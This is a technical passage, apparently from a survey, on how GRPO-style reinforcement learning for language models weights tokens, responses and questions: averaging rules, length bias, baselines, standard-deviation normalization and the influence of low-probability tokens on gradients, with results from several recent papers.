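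Unequal totals could still do harm through the optimizer. Decugis and colleagues showed that advantages with a negative sum can make very rare tokens more likely under Adam, and token weights with a negative sum may do the same. That would be consistent with the drop in accuracy late in the token-averaging runs, though Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Equal weight per token or per response

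Practical advice on averaging still conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends sequence averaging when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve, so that long and short answers count equally in the update. Sequence averaging spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over many tokens, whereas token averaging gives a token in a long wrong answer the same penalty as one in a short wrong answer. The guide wrongly attributes the thin spreading to token averaging. It also describes this as the bias that Dr. GRPO was meant to remove, but Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length that the guide recommends.

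Other developers want every token to have equal weight. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to find objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter responses were more likely to have a positive advantage, so giving their tokens extra weight would have taught the model to report fewer objects. Using a constant divisor prevented this. *Algorithm Design*, documentation for the agent-training program asyncwebrl, gives a similar reason for dividing by a constant 10 instead of the number of steps in a run. Failed runs averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so dividing by the actual number would give each step in an average failed run less than half the weight of a step in an average successful one.

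*EviRover* (2026) takes the opposite view for agents. Under token averaging, a few very long runs can dominate an update, which reduces the number of runs effectively contributing to it. A standard way to calculate this number is to add up the responses' total weights, ignoring signs, then square the sum and divide by the sum of the squared weights. In the four-response example, the result is 4 under sequence averaging and about 2.6 under token averaging.

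#### Why no rule can do both

These developers want both a correct gradient and length neutrality, which cannot generally hold together. Schwab reports that Ding and colleagues studied in July 2026 whether the two are compatible across classes of policies, under explicit assumptions about which distributions a policy can represent. The conflict appears even in a small case.

Suppose a training rule gives every token in a response of length $T$ the weight $f(T)\,(R-b)$, where $f$ is positive and depends only on length, and $b$ is a fixed baseline between 0 and 1. Two requirements on $f$ are:

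- **Unbiasedness.** The average update points along the true gradient, whichever responses happen to be correct.
- **Length invariance.** Two responses with the same advantage have the same total weight, whatever their lengths. Since a response has $T$ tokens, $T f(T)$ must be constant, so $f(T)$ is proportional to $1/T$.

Now take a question with three possible answers. The first two are correct and have lengths $T_1$ and $T_2$, and the third is wrong and has length $T_3$. Their probabilities are $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$. By the score identity, the average update is

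$$(1-b)f(T_1)\nabla\pi_1+(1-b)f(T_2)\nabla\pi_2-b\,f(T_3)\nabla\pi_3$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $\nabla\pi_3=-\nabla\pi_1-\nabla\pi_2$, and the update becomes

$$\big[(1-b)f(T_1)+b f(T_3)\big]\nabla\pi_1+\big[(1-b)f(T_2)+b f(T_3)\big]\nabla\pi_2$$

The true gradient of the success rate is $\nabla\pi_1+\nabla\pi_2$. If training can change $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ separately, the two directions match only when the two brackets are equal, which means $f(T_1)=f(T_2)$. The two correct answers could have any lengths, so $f$ must be the same for every length. But length invariance requires $f$ to be proportional to $1/T$. A rule can meet both requirements only if every response has the same length.

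The argument depends on what the policy can represent. If the model had only one parameter, $\nabla\pi_1$ and $\nabla\pi_2$ would lie on the same line, and unequal weights could still give an update in the right direction. But a language model has billions of parameters and can usually change the probabilities of two answers separately, so this exception helps little in practice.

Failing the first requirement need not be harmful, since sequence averaging still raised the success rate in most of the cases that Schwab checked.

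#### Whether length invariance is worth wanting

Raising average reward does not require giving each response equal total weight. Most trainers want responses to get longer or shorter only for reasons related to reward. The unbiased update already achieves this in simple cases, such as the earlier calculation with answers of 100 and 400 tokens.

Schwab's analysis also shows what a trainer would maximize with a length-invariant rule. With $1/T$ weights and the mean reward as the baseline, the update in the previous section's three-response example is not the gradient of any objective. If the baseline is instead the average of $R/T$ divided by the average of $1/T$, the update is a positive factor times the gradient of that baseline, which is a success rate that weights each response by the inverse of its length.

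For the four responses, taken as equally likely, the ordinary success rate is 50%. The inverse-length version is

$$\frac{1/100+1/400}{1/100+1/400+1/200+1/800}\approx 67\%$$

If both wrong answers became twice as long, it would rise to 80% without any answer becoming correct. This is probably not desirable in any application.

The better argument for length invariance is that it can reduce noise. A handful of very long agent runs can make an unbiased update erratic, and a slightly biased update with less noise may train faster. But a better baseline can also reduce some of this noise without changing the direction of the average update.

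### A baseline weighted by length

The optimal baseline weights each reward by the squared size of the response's score, which is expensive to compute for every response. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) makes it practical by assuming that the scores of different tokens are roughly perpendicular to each other and similar in size. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared size of their sum is then proportional to the number of tokens, and the baseline becomes an average of rewards weighted by length:

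$$b=\frac{\sum_i |y_i|\,R_i}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

In the four-response example, the length-weighted average is $500/1{,}500=1/3$, compared with a plain average of 1/2, so each correct response gets an advantage of +2/3 and each wrong one gets −1/3. Under the same assumption, the noise from each response is roughly proportional to its length times its squared advantage. Summed over the four responses, this falls 11%, from 375 with the plain average to 333 with the length-weighted one. The reduction would be larger if the wrong answers were even longer.

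With a constant divisor, these advantages give each correct token twice the weight of a wrong one. Balanced aggregation gives the same 2:1 ratio, and the two ratios match whenever rewards are 0 or 1. In that case the length-weighted baseline is $N_+/(N_++N_-)$, so correct and wrong tokens have weights in the ratio $N_-:N_+$, which equals the ratio $1/N_+:1/N_-$ under balanced aggregation. Within a group, the two methods therefore differ only in step size.

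So the sign-length coupling that Huang and colleagues set out to remove is better understood as a poor choice of baseline than as a bias. In a large group, changing the balance between tokens from correct and wrong responses doesn't change the average update direction for a question, because the correct responses alone point along the true gradient on average, and so do the wrong ones. It does change the noise, and therefore how clipping and Adam behave. This agrees with the experiments, in which the rules led to similar peak performance and differed mainly in how well they sustained it.

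The equivalence is less reassuring in small groups. If only one response is correct, $N_+$ is that response's length, and balanced aggregation gives its tokens the same weight as sequence averaging does. So the preference for short correct answers returns on questions where correct answers are rare. A length-weighted baseline with a constant divisor avoids this preference if the trainer computes each response's baseline from the *other* responses in the group.

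#### Cognition's use of it

Cognition used such a baseline to train SWE-2, a coding agent built from Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). The company has used a length-weighted reward baseline since an earlier model, SWE-1.6, and reports that it significantly stabilizes training. Schwab also describes the baseline's purpose as reducing variance.

SWE-2's reward is $R=S-\lambda_eC$, where $S$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the cost of the run, and $\lambda_e$ is a penalty that depends on how much effort the user requested. Long runs tend to cost more, so they would get lower rewards even when they succeed. If Cognition simply weights rewards by length, its baseline is lower than the plain average, and the choice of baseline matters more than it would if length and reward were unrelated.

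SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a coding benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Kimi K3. The gain is weak evidence about the baseline, because Cognition also tripled the number of training environments and introduced the cost penalties. The company has continued to train on Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning for SWE-2.1, released in November 2026 (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2.1*, 2026).

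The assumption that all tokens have scores of similar size is only roughly true. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (ICML 2026) derives a baseline that accounts for differences between tokens, and approximates it without the compute-intensive gradient calculation. The method is meant for long tasks, where growing noise in the gradient can make training collapse.

### How long the responses should be

A change in length is hard to interpret without knowing whether longer responses help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* studies this by training many policies that differ mainly in length. The study used mathematics problems for all three of its models, which had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and programming problems for one.

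One of its methods, ALP, rewards a correct answer with 1 and subtracts $\beta$ times the response's length times the share of correct responses to that question, where the share counts as at least $1/G$. The length penalty is therefore larger for easy questions than for hard ones. With $\beta=0$ the method is DAPO's token averaging, and larger values of $\beta$ produce shorter responses.

In many of the settings, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell, most clearly for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best policy trained with ALP averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7%, while the policy trained without a penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. The pattern was milder for Qwen3-1.7B, where the policy without a penalty did as well as the best penalized one, or slightly better.

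The study also recorded the most common answer among many samples for each problem. The share of problems on which that answer was correct kept rising with length, so the longest policies had not simply become worse at the problems. But their individual samples strayed from the most common answer more often. Suppose a policy's most common answer is right on 50 problems out of 100, and the policy gives that answer 90% of the time. Ignoring correct samples on the other problems, a single sample is right 45% of the time. If longer reasoning makes the most common answer right on 55 problems but reduces how often the policy gives it to 75%, a single sample is right about 41% of the time.

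The best length therefore depends on whether people take a majority vote over many samples, which may favor the longer responses, or sample once, which may favor the shorter ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a length penalty also changes which answers training reinforces, and the best penalty varied between models and methods. It still gives a reason not to treat growth in length as a benefit in itself. If responses lengthen after a switch from sequence averaging to a constant divisor, the trainer would need to check the accuracy of both single samples and the majority answer before deciding whether to add a length penalty to the reward.

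## Weighting questions by how hard they are

The rules for averaging over length decide how much each token counts. GRPO's other divisor, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, decides how much each question counts. In the four-response example it only doubles the advantages, from ±0.5 to ±1. If one response in four were correct, the standard deviation would be 0.43, and the advantages would be +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. (The same division can magnify small extra rewards, such as a length penalty, when every answer is correct.)

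### The arcsine objective

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a reward of 0 or 1 has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group the measured standard deviation is close to this value, so without clipping or length weights the average update for the question is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

The true gradient $\nabla p$ is multiplied by about 10 at $p=0.01$ and $p=0.99$, but only by 2 at $p=0.5$. Because of this weighting, training maximizes the arcsine objective mentioned earlier instead of the average of $p$.

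Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this objective and show that other common rules maximize other increasing functions of $p$. The table gives the weights for large groups.

| Rule | Objective | Weight at $p=0.01$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
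| Divide by variance instead | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| Train on correct answers only, averaged | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |

Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings the objective closer to $p$, so a trainer can also choose an objective in between.

### Arguments for and against the weighting

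All four objectives are highest when the model always answers correctly, so a policy flexible enough to do that on every question would learn to do so under any of them. The choice of objective matters when an update has to favour some questions over others. Raising one question's success rate from 1% to 4% adds about as much to the arcsine objective as raising another's from 50% to 60%. The plain average counts the first gain as 3 percentage points and the second as 10.

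The best argument for the weighting is that the plain gradient learns very slowly from hard questions. In the earlier one-parameter model, where $p=\sigma(z)$, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 25 times smaller when $p$ is 1% than when it is 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the gap to a factor of 5. A developer who wants the model to learn problems it can barely solve may prefer the weighted version.

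Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with a KL penalty, assuming that each round of training reaches its optimum. The new odds of success are then the reference policy's odds multiplied by $\exp\big(1/(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)})\big)$, where $p$ is the success rate after the previous round. Without the division by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the multiplier would be $\exp(1/\beta)$ for every question. With $\beta=1$, far larger than trainers use, one round from the reference policy would take a question from 10% to 76% with the division and to 23% without it. A question at 50% would reach 88% with the division and 73% without it. A smaller $\beta$ would also speed up learning, but equally on every question.

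*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical argument. On the scale $\arcsin\sqrt p$, $n$ samples measure a success rate $p$ with roughly the same precision, a variance of about $1/(4n)$, over most of its range. In large groups, GRPO gives every question equal weight on that scale. But the argument concerns how precisely we can measure success, which need not match how much a success is worth.

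One objection is that the weights are as large for questions the model nearly always answers correctly as for those it nearly always fails, so going from 96% to 99% counts as much as going from 1% to 4%. An argument about learning from rare successes supports only the large weights on hard questions. Liu and colleagues also object that reinforcement learning normally rescales advantages across a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weights of questions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the other objectives to $p$, though they expect the best choice to depend on the task.

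### Small groups flatten the weights

Many trainers sample only 8 or 16 responses per question, and then the weights are much less extreme. If $m$ of $G$ responses are correct, the exact weight on $\nabla p$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{m(G-m)}\big]}{G\,p(1-p)}$$

which is equivalent to a formula that Okonkwo and colleagues derive. For rare successes it approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ instead of growing without limit.

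| Success rate | Weight, groups of 8 | Weight, groups of 64 | Weight, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

With eight responses per question, a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time counts only 1.4 times as much as one it answers correctly 50% of the time, rather than the five times implied by the true standard deviations. Most groups for the harder question contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. When a correct answer appears, the group's success rate is at least 12.5%, so the group's standard deviation is never as small as the true one.

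### What is biased in a mixed group

When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study the groups with mixed outcomes. Most of their analysis leaves out the standard deviation.

For a question with $p=0.1$ and eight responses, all eight are wrong in 43% of groups. Without these groups, the average success rate is $0.1/0.57\approx0.176$ instead of 0.1. The baseline in a mixed group is therefore too high by 0.076 on average, which makes the advantages too low by the same amount. At $p=0.9$ the error has the same size and the opposite sign. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy consequently learns too little from hard questions and too much from easy ones.

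This conclusion doesn't follow, because the omitted groups contain the opposite error. Their baseline is 0, too low by 0.1, and the two errors cancel exactly over all groups. The revised paper acknowledges that there is no bias before the selection. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update over all groups is the true gradient times $1-1/G$, here 7/8, for both hard and easy questions.

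At $p=0.1$, a correct answer's advantage averages 0.7875 in mixed groups, below its true value of 0.9, but the ratio is again the harmless factor of 7/8. Leaving out all-wrong groups can't affect correct answers, since no such group contains one. The average advantage of wrong answers changes from −0.1 to −0.168 when only mixed groups are counted.

So the paper's bias is an average error over mixed groups only. Whether it affects training depends on how the trainer fills the batch. DAPO discards uniform groups and replaces them with groups for new questions. A group for a question at $p=0.1$ is then kept only 57% of the time, but its average update when kept is $0.875/0.57\approx1.54$ times the true gradient, so the average update per sampled group is still 0.875 times the true gradient. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that, in general, discarding uniform groups changes the overall step size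 but not the balance between questions.

The balance does change if the trainer keeps resampling the *same* question until it produces a mixed group. Every question then contributes equally often, with a weight of 0.88 at $p=0.5$, 1.54 at $p=0.1$ and 11.3 at $p=0.01$. This selection has a large effect and gives hard questions too much weight.

It could also matter if a trainer uses the success rate in mixed groups to estimate how hard a question is. However, the theorem describes the group's success rate given the true rate, while the trainer has to infer the true rate from the group. Yang and colleagues tested something closer to the trainer's problem. They picked 100 questions, 50 from each of two datasets, that Qwen3-4B-Base had answered correctly in exactly one of eight attempts, then sampled 128 responses to each. On MATH, 24 of the 50 had a success rate below one in eight, and on DAPO-Math-17k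 only 15 did. If such groups usually made questions look too easy, both numbers should have been well over 25.

### A correction that adds more weighting

The proposed correction, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy over recent batches. If a group's success rate is below this estimate by $d$, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of correct answers by $\lambda e^{d}$ and those of wrong answers by $\lambda e^{-d}$. If the rate is above the estimate by $d$, the two factors swap. With an estimate of 0.5 and one correct answer in eight, $d$ is 0.375, so the factors are 1.45 and 0.69 before multiplying by $\lambda$.

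In a large group with $p=0.125$, these factors multiply the average update by $0.875\times1.45+0.125\times0.69\approx1.36$. The multiplier is the same at $p=0.875$ and is 1 at $p=0.5$. HA-DW therefore adds to the weight GRPO already gives very hard and very easy questions.

Adding HA-DW to GRPO improved accuracy in all three models that Yang and colleagues trained on MATH with eight responses per question. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 25.7% to 27.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Over five runs of Qwen3-4B-Base, every benchmark improved, by between 1.4 and 3.2 points. Doubling the number of responses per question to 16 without HA-DW raised that model's average only to 47.0%.

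These runs did not filter out uniform groups, so the selection bias was absent from their average updates. The gains are better evidence that extra weight on some questions helps. On 500 MATH test problems, accuracy improved by 3.4 points at the two hardest levels and differed little at the others. Neither explanation accounts for the effect of the constant $\lambda$. It multiplies every advantage alike, and AdamW should largely cancel that scaling, yet average accuracy ranged from 46.5% at $\lambda=0.5$ to 48.7% at $\lambda=1.3$.

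Giving rare successes more weight also makes grading errors more harmful. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards on some of the hard training questions, accuracy fell to 43.5% with GRPO and 44.1% with HA-DW, so HA-DW's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

Sampling a question twice as often doubles its influence, so choosing which questions to sample is also a way of weighting them. ARCUS, by Okonkwo and colleagues, predicts each question's success rate from past groups and samples questions near a target difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.6% over six benchmarks when trained with ARCUS and 34.8% with GRPO. Replacing uniform groups, as DAPO does, gave 36.5% and needed more than twice as many responses as ARCUS.

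### Lucky guesses

A rare correct answer may also be a guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, September 2026) points out that a single correct answer among sixteen has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$, compared with 1 if half the group is correct. GRPO gives it that advantage whether the model worked the answer out or guessed.

Wang and colleagues consider two main settings. The first is questions with few possible answers. They include multiple-choice questions and 56% of the problems in MATH, because the answers to those problems are small integers, simple fractions and the like. Always answering "2" would score 2.7% on MATH. The second is search agents, which look up information over several turns and get a reward only for the final answer, so a run with useless searches can earn as much as a well-planned one.

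Rewarding correct guesses is a real problem. If a model can reason its way through a four-option question 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, it is right 32.5% of the time, and more than two thirds of its correct answers are guesses. But dividing by the standard deviation adds little to this problem. At the 25% success rate of pure guessing, the large-group weight is 2.3, only slightly more than the weight of 2 at 50%. Only about 5% of groups of sixteen pure guesses contain exactly one correct answer.

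The proposed replacement, SignBalance, gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer minus the ratio of correct to wrong answers in the group. If fifteen of sixteen answers are correct, the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −15. A lucky guess still gets the same advantage as a reasoned correct answer to the same question, so SignBalance can't teach the model to tell them apart. It does change how questions are weighted relative to each other. In large groups, the weight becomes $1/(1-p)$, which is about 1 at $p=0.01$, 2 at $p=0.5$ and 100 at $p=0.99$, so easy questions get more weight.

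Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH and tested it on eight benchmarks. SignBalance averaged 36.6%, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO. It scored about six points higher than GRPO on two multiple-choice tests, SAT-Math and AQuA, though the SAT-Math gain may be only four questions, since the scores on that test are all multiples of 1/64. On MATH-500, it scored 53.6%, compared with 56.6% for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-3B-Base, on a partly different set of tests, the average rose from 42.8% to 43.8%.

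Fewer rewarded guesses probably don't explain the multiple-choice gains. Only 46 of the 7,399 training problems that Wang and colleagues classified were multiple-choice, so training could rarely reward a guessed letter.

For the search agents, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.8% over six question-answering datasets. Search-R1, whose set-up Wang and colleagues followed, averaged 36.0%. Almost all of the gain came from two datasets that require combining several facts. On the other four, the difference was under half a point.

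The same experiments also suggest that dividing by the standard deviation may matter little at this group size. Wang and colleagues varied only how they computed advantages. On the smaller model, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, both averaged 34.2%. On the larger one, GRPO averaged 42.8% and Dr. GRPO 42.5%.

### Failed answers with positive advantages

With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer never scores above the group's mean, but with graded rewards it can. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, by rating each from −2 to 2. The model's reward was 1 or 0.5 if it rated the correct solution higher, and otherwise −1, or −2 for the worst misjudgements.

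In one group, the mean reward was −1.125. A response that preferred the wrong solution received a reward of −1, so its advantage was +0.125. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

CoRPO replaces the baseline with the group mean or a correctness threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, the response above gets an advantage of −1. The table shows average accuracy over 16 samples per problem.

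| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO (%) | CoRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did worse on the kind of problem it was trained on and better on the other kind, but a difference of 0.2 points means little. Garg and colleagues see the pattern as a sign that GRPO overfits to its training domain.

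A positive advantage for a failed answer is not an estimator bias. If some failures earn −1 and others −2, shifting probability from the worse failures to the milder ones raises average reward, which is the training objective. A trainer who sees no value in milder failures can give all failures the same reward.

CoRPO also changes the average update less than it appears to. On a question so hard that every group's mean is below 0, CoRPO's baseline is always 0, and a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Any effect on such questions must come from noise, clipping or the optimizer. When a whole group fails, for example, CoRPO pushes down every sampled response, which leaves more probability for responses the model has not yet sampled. Early in training, about 70% of samples had the threshold as their baseline. Positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss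 as negative ones, whereas under GRPO the two contributed equally.

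## Unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients

The divisors in GRPO set each token's weight. Even with equal weights, some tokens move the parameters much further than others, because unlikely tokens have larger scores than likely ones. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, argue that unlikely tokens therefore dominate the update.

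### The gradient for one sampled token

The softmax gives token $j$ the probability $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_m e^{z_m}$, where the $z$ are the logits. If the software draws token $k$, its log-probability is $z_k-\log\sum_m e^{z_m}$. The derivative of this is $1-p_k$ for the token's own logit and $-p_j$ for every other logit, so the size of the gradient is

$$\|\nabla_z\log p_k\|=\sqrt{(1-p_k)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}p_j^2}$$

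The other probabilities add up to $1-p_k$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-p_k)^2$. The gradient's size therefore lies between $1-p_k$ and 1.41 times that. Yang and colleagues extend these bounds to the network's inner layers, assuming that no layer stretches or shrinks a gradient beyond fixed limits. They also measured the gradient over all of a model's parameters and found that its size was roughly proportional to $1-p_k$.

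The table applies the formula to a choice among three tokens. The last column shows the sampled token's probability after one step of size 0.1 on the logits, with an advantage of +1.

| Token | Probability | Gradient on the logits of A, B and C | Size | Size times probability | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.10, −0.09, −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.121 | 0.902 |
| B | 0.09 | −0.90, +0.91, −0.01 | 1.28 | 0.115 | 0.106 |
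| C | 0.01 | −0.90, −0.09, +0.99 | 1.34 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

Drawing C moves the logits ten times as far as drawing A.

### What "dominate" can mean

The gradient estimator is unbiased, although Yang and colleagues call this effect a source of update bias. The calculation uses the exact score, so its average over draws is the true gradient. The large gradients of unlikely tokens make up for how rarely those tokens are sampled. When each token's gradient is multiplied by its probability, A and B contribute almost equally, and C contributes about a ninth as much as A.

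*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues the opposite, that REINFORCE updates unlikely tokens too weakly, because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the score. Both descriptions are correct, since Yang and colleagues describe the effect of one draw and the other paper describes the average over all draws.

Ranking by the change in probability gives yet another order. The first-order expansion in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows that the sampled token's probability changes by about $\eta A\,p_k$ times the squared size of its gradient, where $\eta$ is the step size. B gains the most. C's probability rises by a fifth of its original value, but in absolute terms it gains only slightly more than A.

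The dominance of unlikely tokens is clearest in the gradient noise. Suppose the reward depends only on other parts of the response, so the advantage is +1 or −1 regardless of which token the model picks here. The average update is zero, so the mean squared size of the gradient measures the noise. B and C account for 91% of it, although the model picks one of them only 10% of the time.

Positions where the model is nearly certain contribute very little gradient on average. If one token has probability 0.999 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.001, the products of gradient size and probability sum to 0.003, compared with 0.25 for the three tokens in the table.

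### Updating only the unlikely tokens

Yang and colleagues tested how much the updates for some tokens change the probabilities of others. They took batches from GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. They sorted the sampled tokens into four groups by probability, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and applied an update from one group at a time.

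Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities in all four groups in nearly the same pattern as the full update, while updating only those above 0.75 gave a very different pattern. The probabilities of the likely tokens even changed more when the update used only the unlikely tokens than when it used only the likely ones.

An update should make tokens with positive advantages more likely. The higher such a token's probability already was, the less often it increased. Above 0.75, it increased for slightly fewer than half of the tokens.

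An exact gradient would partly produce this result too. If a nearly certain token has no effect on success, the pushes from correct and wrong responses cancel on average, as they do for a shared opening, and noise determines which way its probability moves. The count also gives a fall from 0.9990 to 0.9989 the same weight as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. The experiment is good evidence that updates from unlikely tokens change the probabilities of likely ones, but weaker evidence that these changes do harm.

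### Advantage Reweighting and Lopti

Yang and colleagues propose two corrections. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

$$\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+(1-\alpha)$$

The puzzle experiments used $\alpha=0.3$, so tokens A, B and C keep 97%, 73% and 70% of their advantages. This reduces the ratio of C's gradient to A's from about 10 to 7. The mathematics experiments used $\alpha=0.1$, so even the rarest token keeps 90% of its advantage.

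Lopti (low-probability token isolation) updates the policy twice on each batch, first with the tokens whose probability is at most 0.5 and then with the rest. If the first update lowers the probability of a likely token from a good response, that token's gradient grows, so the second update does more to restore the probability. When the order was reversed, accuracy was much worse than with ordinary GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. The reversed version takes just as many steps, so extra steps alone can't explain Lopti's gains.

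On the puzzles, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO rose, in relative terms, by 35.9% with Advantage Reweighting, 38.5% with Lopti and 46.2% with both. The table gives absolute accuracy for two other comparisons, one of them using REINFORCE++, which has no value network and normalizes advantages over the whole batch.

| Training | No correction (%) | Reweighting (%) | Lopti (%) | Both (%) |
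|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, REINFORCE++, 3B | 23 | 34 | 29 | 41 |
| Puzzles, REINFORCE++, 7B | 56 | 67 | 72 | 79 |
| Mathematics (DSR-Uniform), GRPO, 7B | 39.0 | 40.0 | 39.6 | – |
| Mathematics (ORZ), GRPO, 7B | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | – |

The gains on the puzzles are large, and with GRPO they were largest on puzzles with many characters. On mathematics the gains are about one point, and combining the methods did not increase them. Every run used the same random seed, so the mathematics results could be due to chance. The methods also need careful tuning. On the puzzles, values of $\alpha$ outside 0.2 to 0.3 could make GRPO perform worse than it did with no correction, yet the best value for REINFORCE++ was 0.1. Advantage Reweighting adds almost no computing time, while Lopti made each training step 40 to 45% longer.

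### Training on uncertain tokens on purpose

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came out a month after Yang and colleagues' paper and recommended nearly the opposite. Its method uses gradients from only the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. These tokens often connect steps of reasoning ("however", "because", "suppose"), and Wang and colleagues call them forks because the solution can continue in different directions from them. In their sample of a million tokens, over half had entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was almost certain which token came next.

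| Base model | All tokens (%) | Top 20% by entropy (%) | Tokens per response, all | Tokens per response, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The models were trained with DAPO, and the accuracies are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The 8B model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens than when trained on all of them.

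The softmax calculation makes it less surprising that four fifths of the tokens are dispensable, since near-certain positions contribute little to the gradient. It doesn't explain why dropping those tokens improved the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dropped tokens hinder exploration. The responses also became longer, which may have helped by itself.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because entropy is a property of a position, not of the token drawn there. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.36. The cutoff for the top 20% in the sample of a million tokens was 0.67, so entropy selection would discard this position, even if the sampled token is C, which has a large gradient. Advantage Reweighting would also reduce C's influence. The methods disagree about positions with several plausible continuations. If four tokens each have probability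 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, so entropy selection would keep the sampled token, while reweighting would cut its advantage by 22%.

*GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) selects tokens by estimated gradient size, approximated as entropy times the token's weight in the update. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on the top 20% of tokens by this estimate gave an average accuracy of 41.6%, compared with 41.1% for all tokens and 40.0% for the top 20% by entropy alone. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 50.1%, 48.5% and 48.8%, in the same order.

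The same experiments show that training on tokens with small gradients also helps. When Lv, Zhang and Zhang trained the smaller model only on the 80% of tokens with the smallest estimated gradients, accuracy still rose from 13.0% to 34.7%, about three quarters of the gain from training on all tokens. Part of this gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

### Two updates per batch or sixteen

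*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (June 2026) tries to reconcile the two recommendations. It shares an author, Xufang Luo, with the paper by Yang and colleagues. It compares the gradient from different groups of tokens with the gradient from all tokens, and measures the angle between their main directions, where 0° means identical and 90° means unrelated.

| Tokens | Size relative to the full gradient | Angle to the full gradient |
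|---|---|---|
| Probability below 0.2 | 409% | 27.8° |
| Probability above 0.8 | 50% | 42.9° |
| High entropy | 340% | 44.2° |

The unlikely tokens' gradient can be larger than the full gradient if the other tokens' gradients partly cancel it, or if the researchers averaged each group's gradient over only that group's tokens. The paper doesn't specify which. If they averaged within each group, 409% describes a typical unlikely token rather than the group's total influence. For example, if a tenth of all tokens had probabilities below 0.2, the group would contribute a gradient 41% as large as the full one. The angles are the same either way, and they support the claim that unlikely tokens largely set the direction of the update.

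The proposed explanation for the conflicting results is that Yang and colleagues made 2 updates per batch, while Wang and colleagues made 16. With few updates, unlikely tokens dominate the gradient and add noise, so damping them should help. With many updates, clipping removes a large share of the unlikely tokens and likely tokens come to dominate, so damping the unlikely ones further should be harmful.

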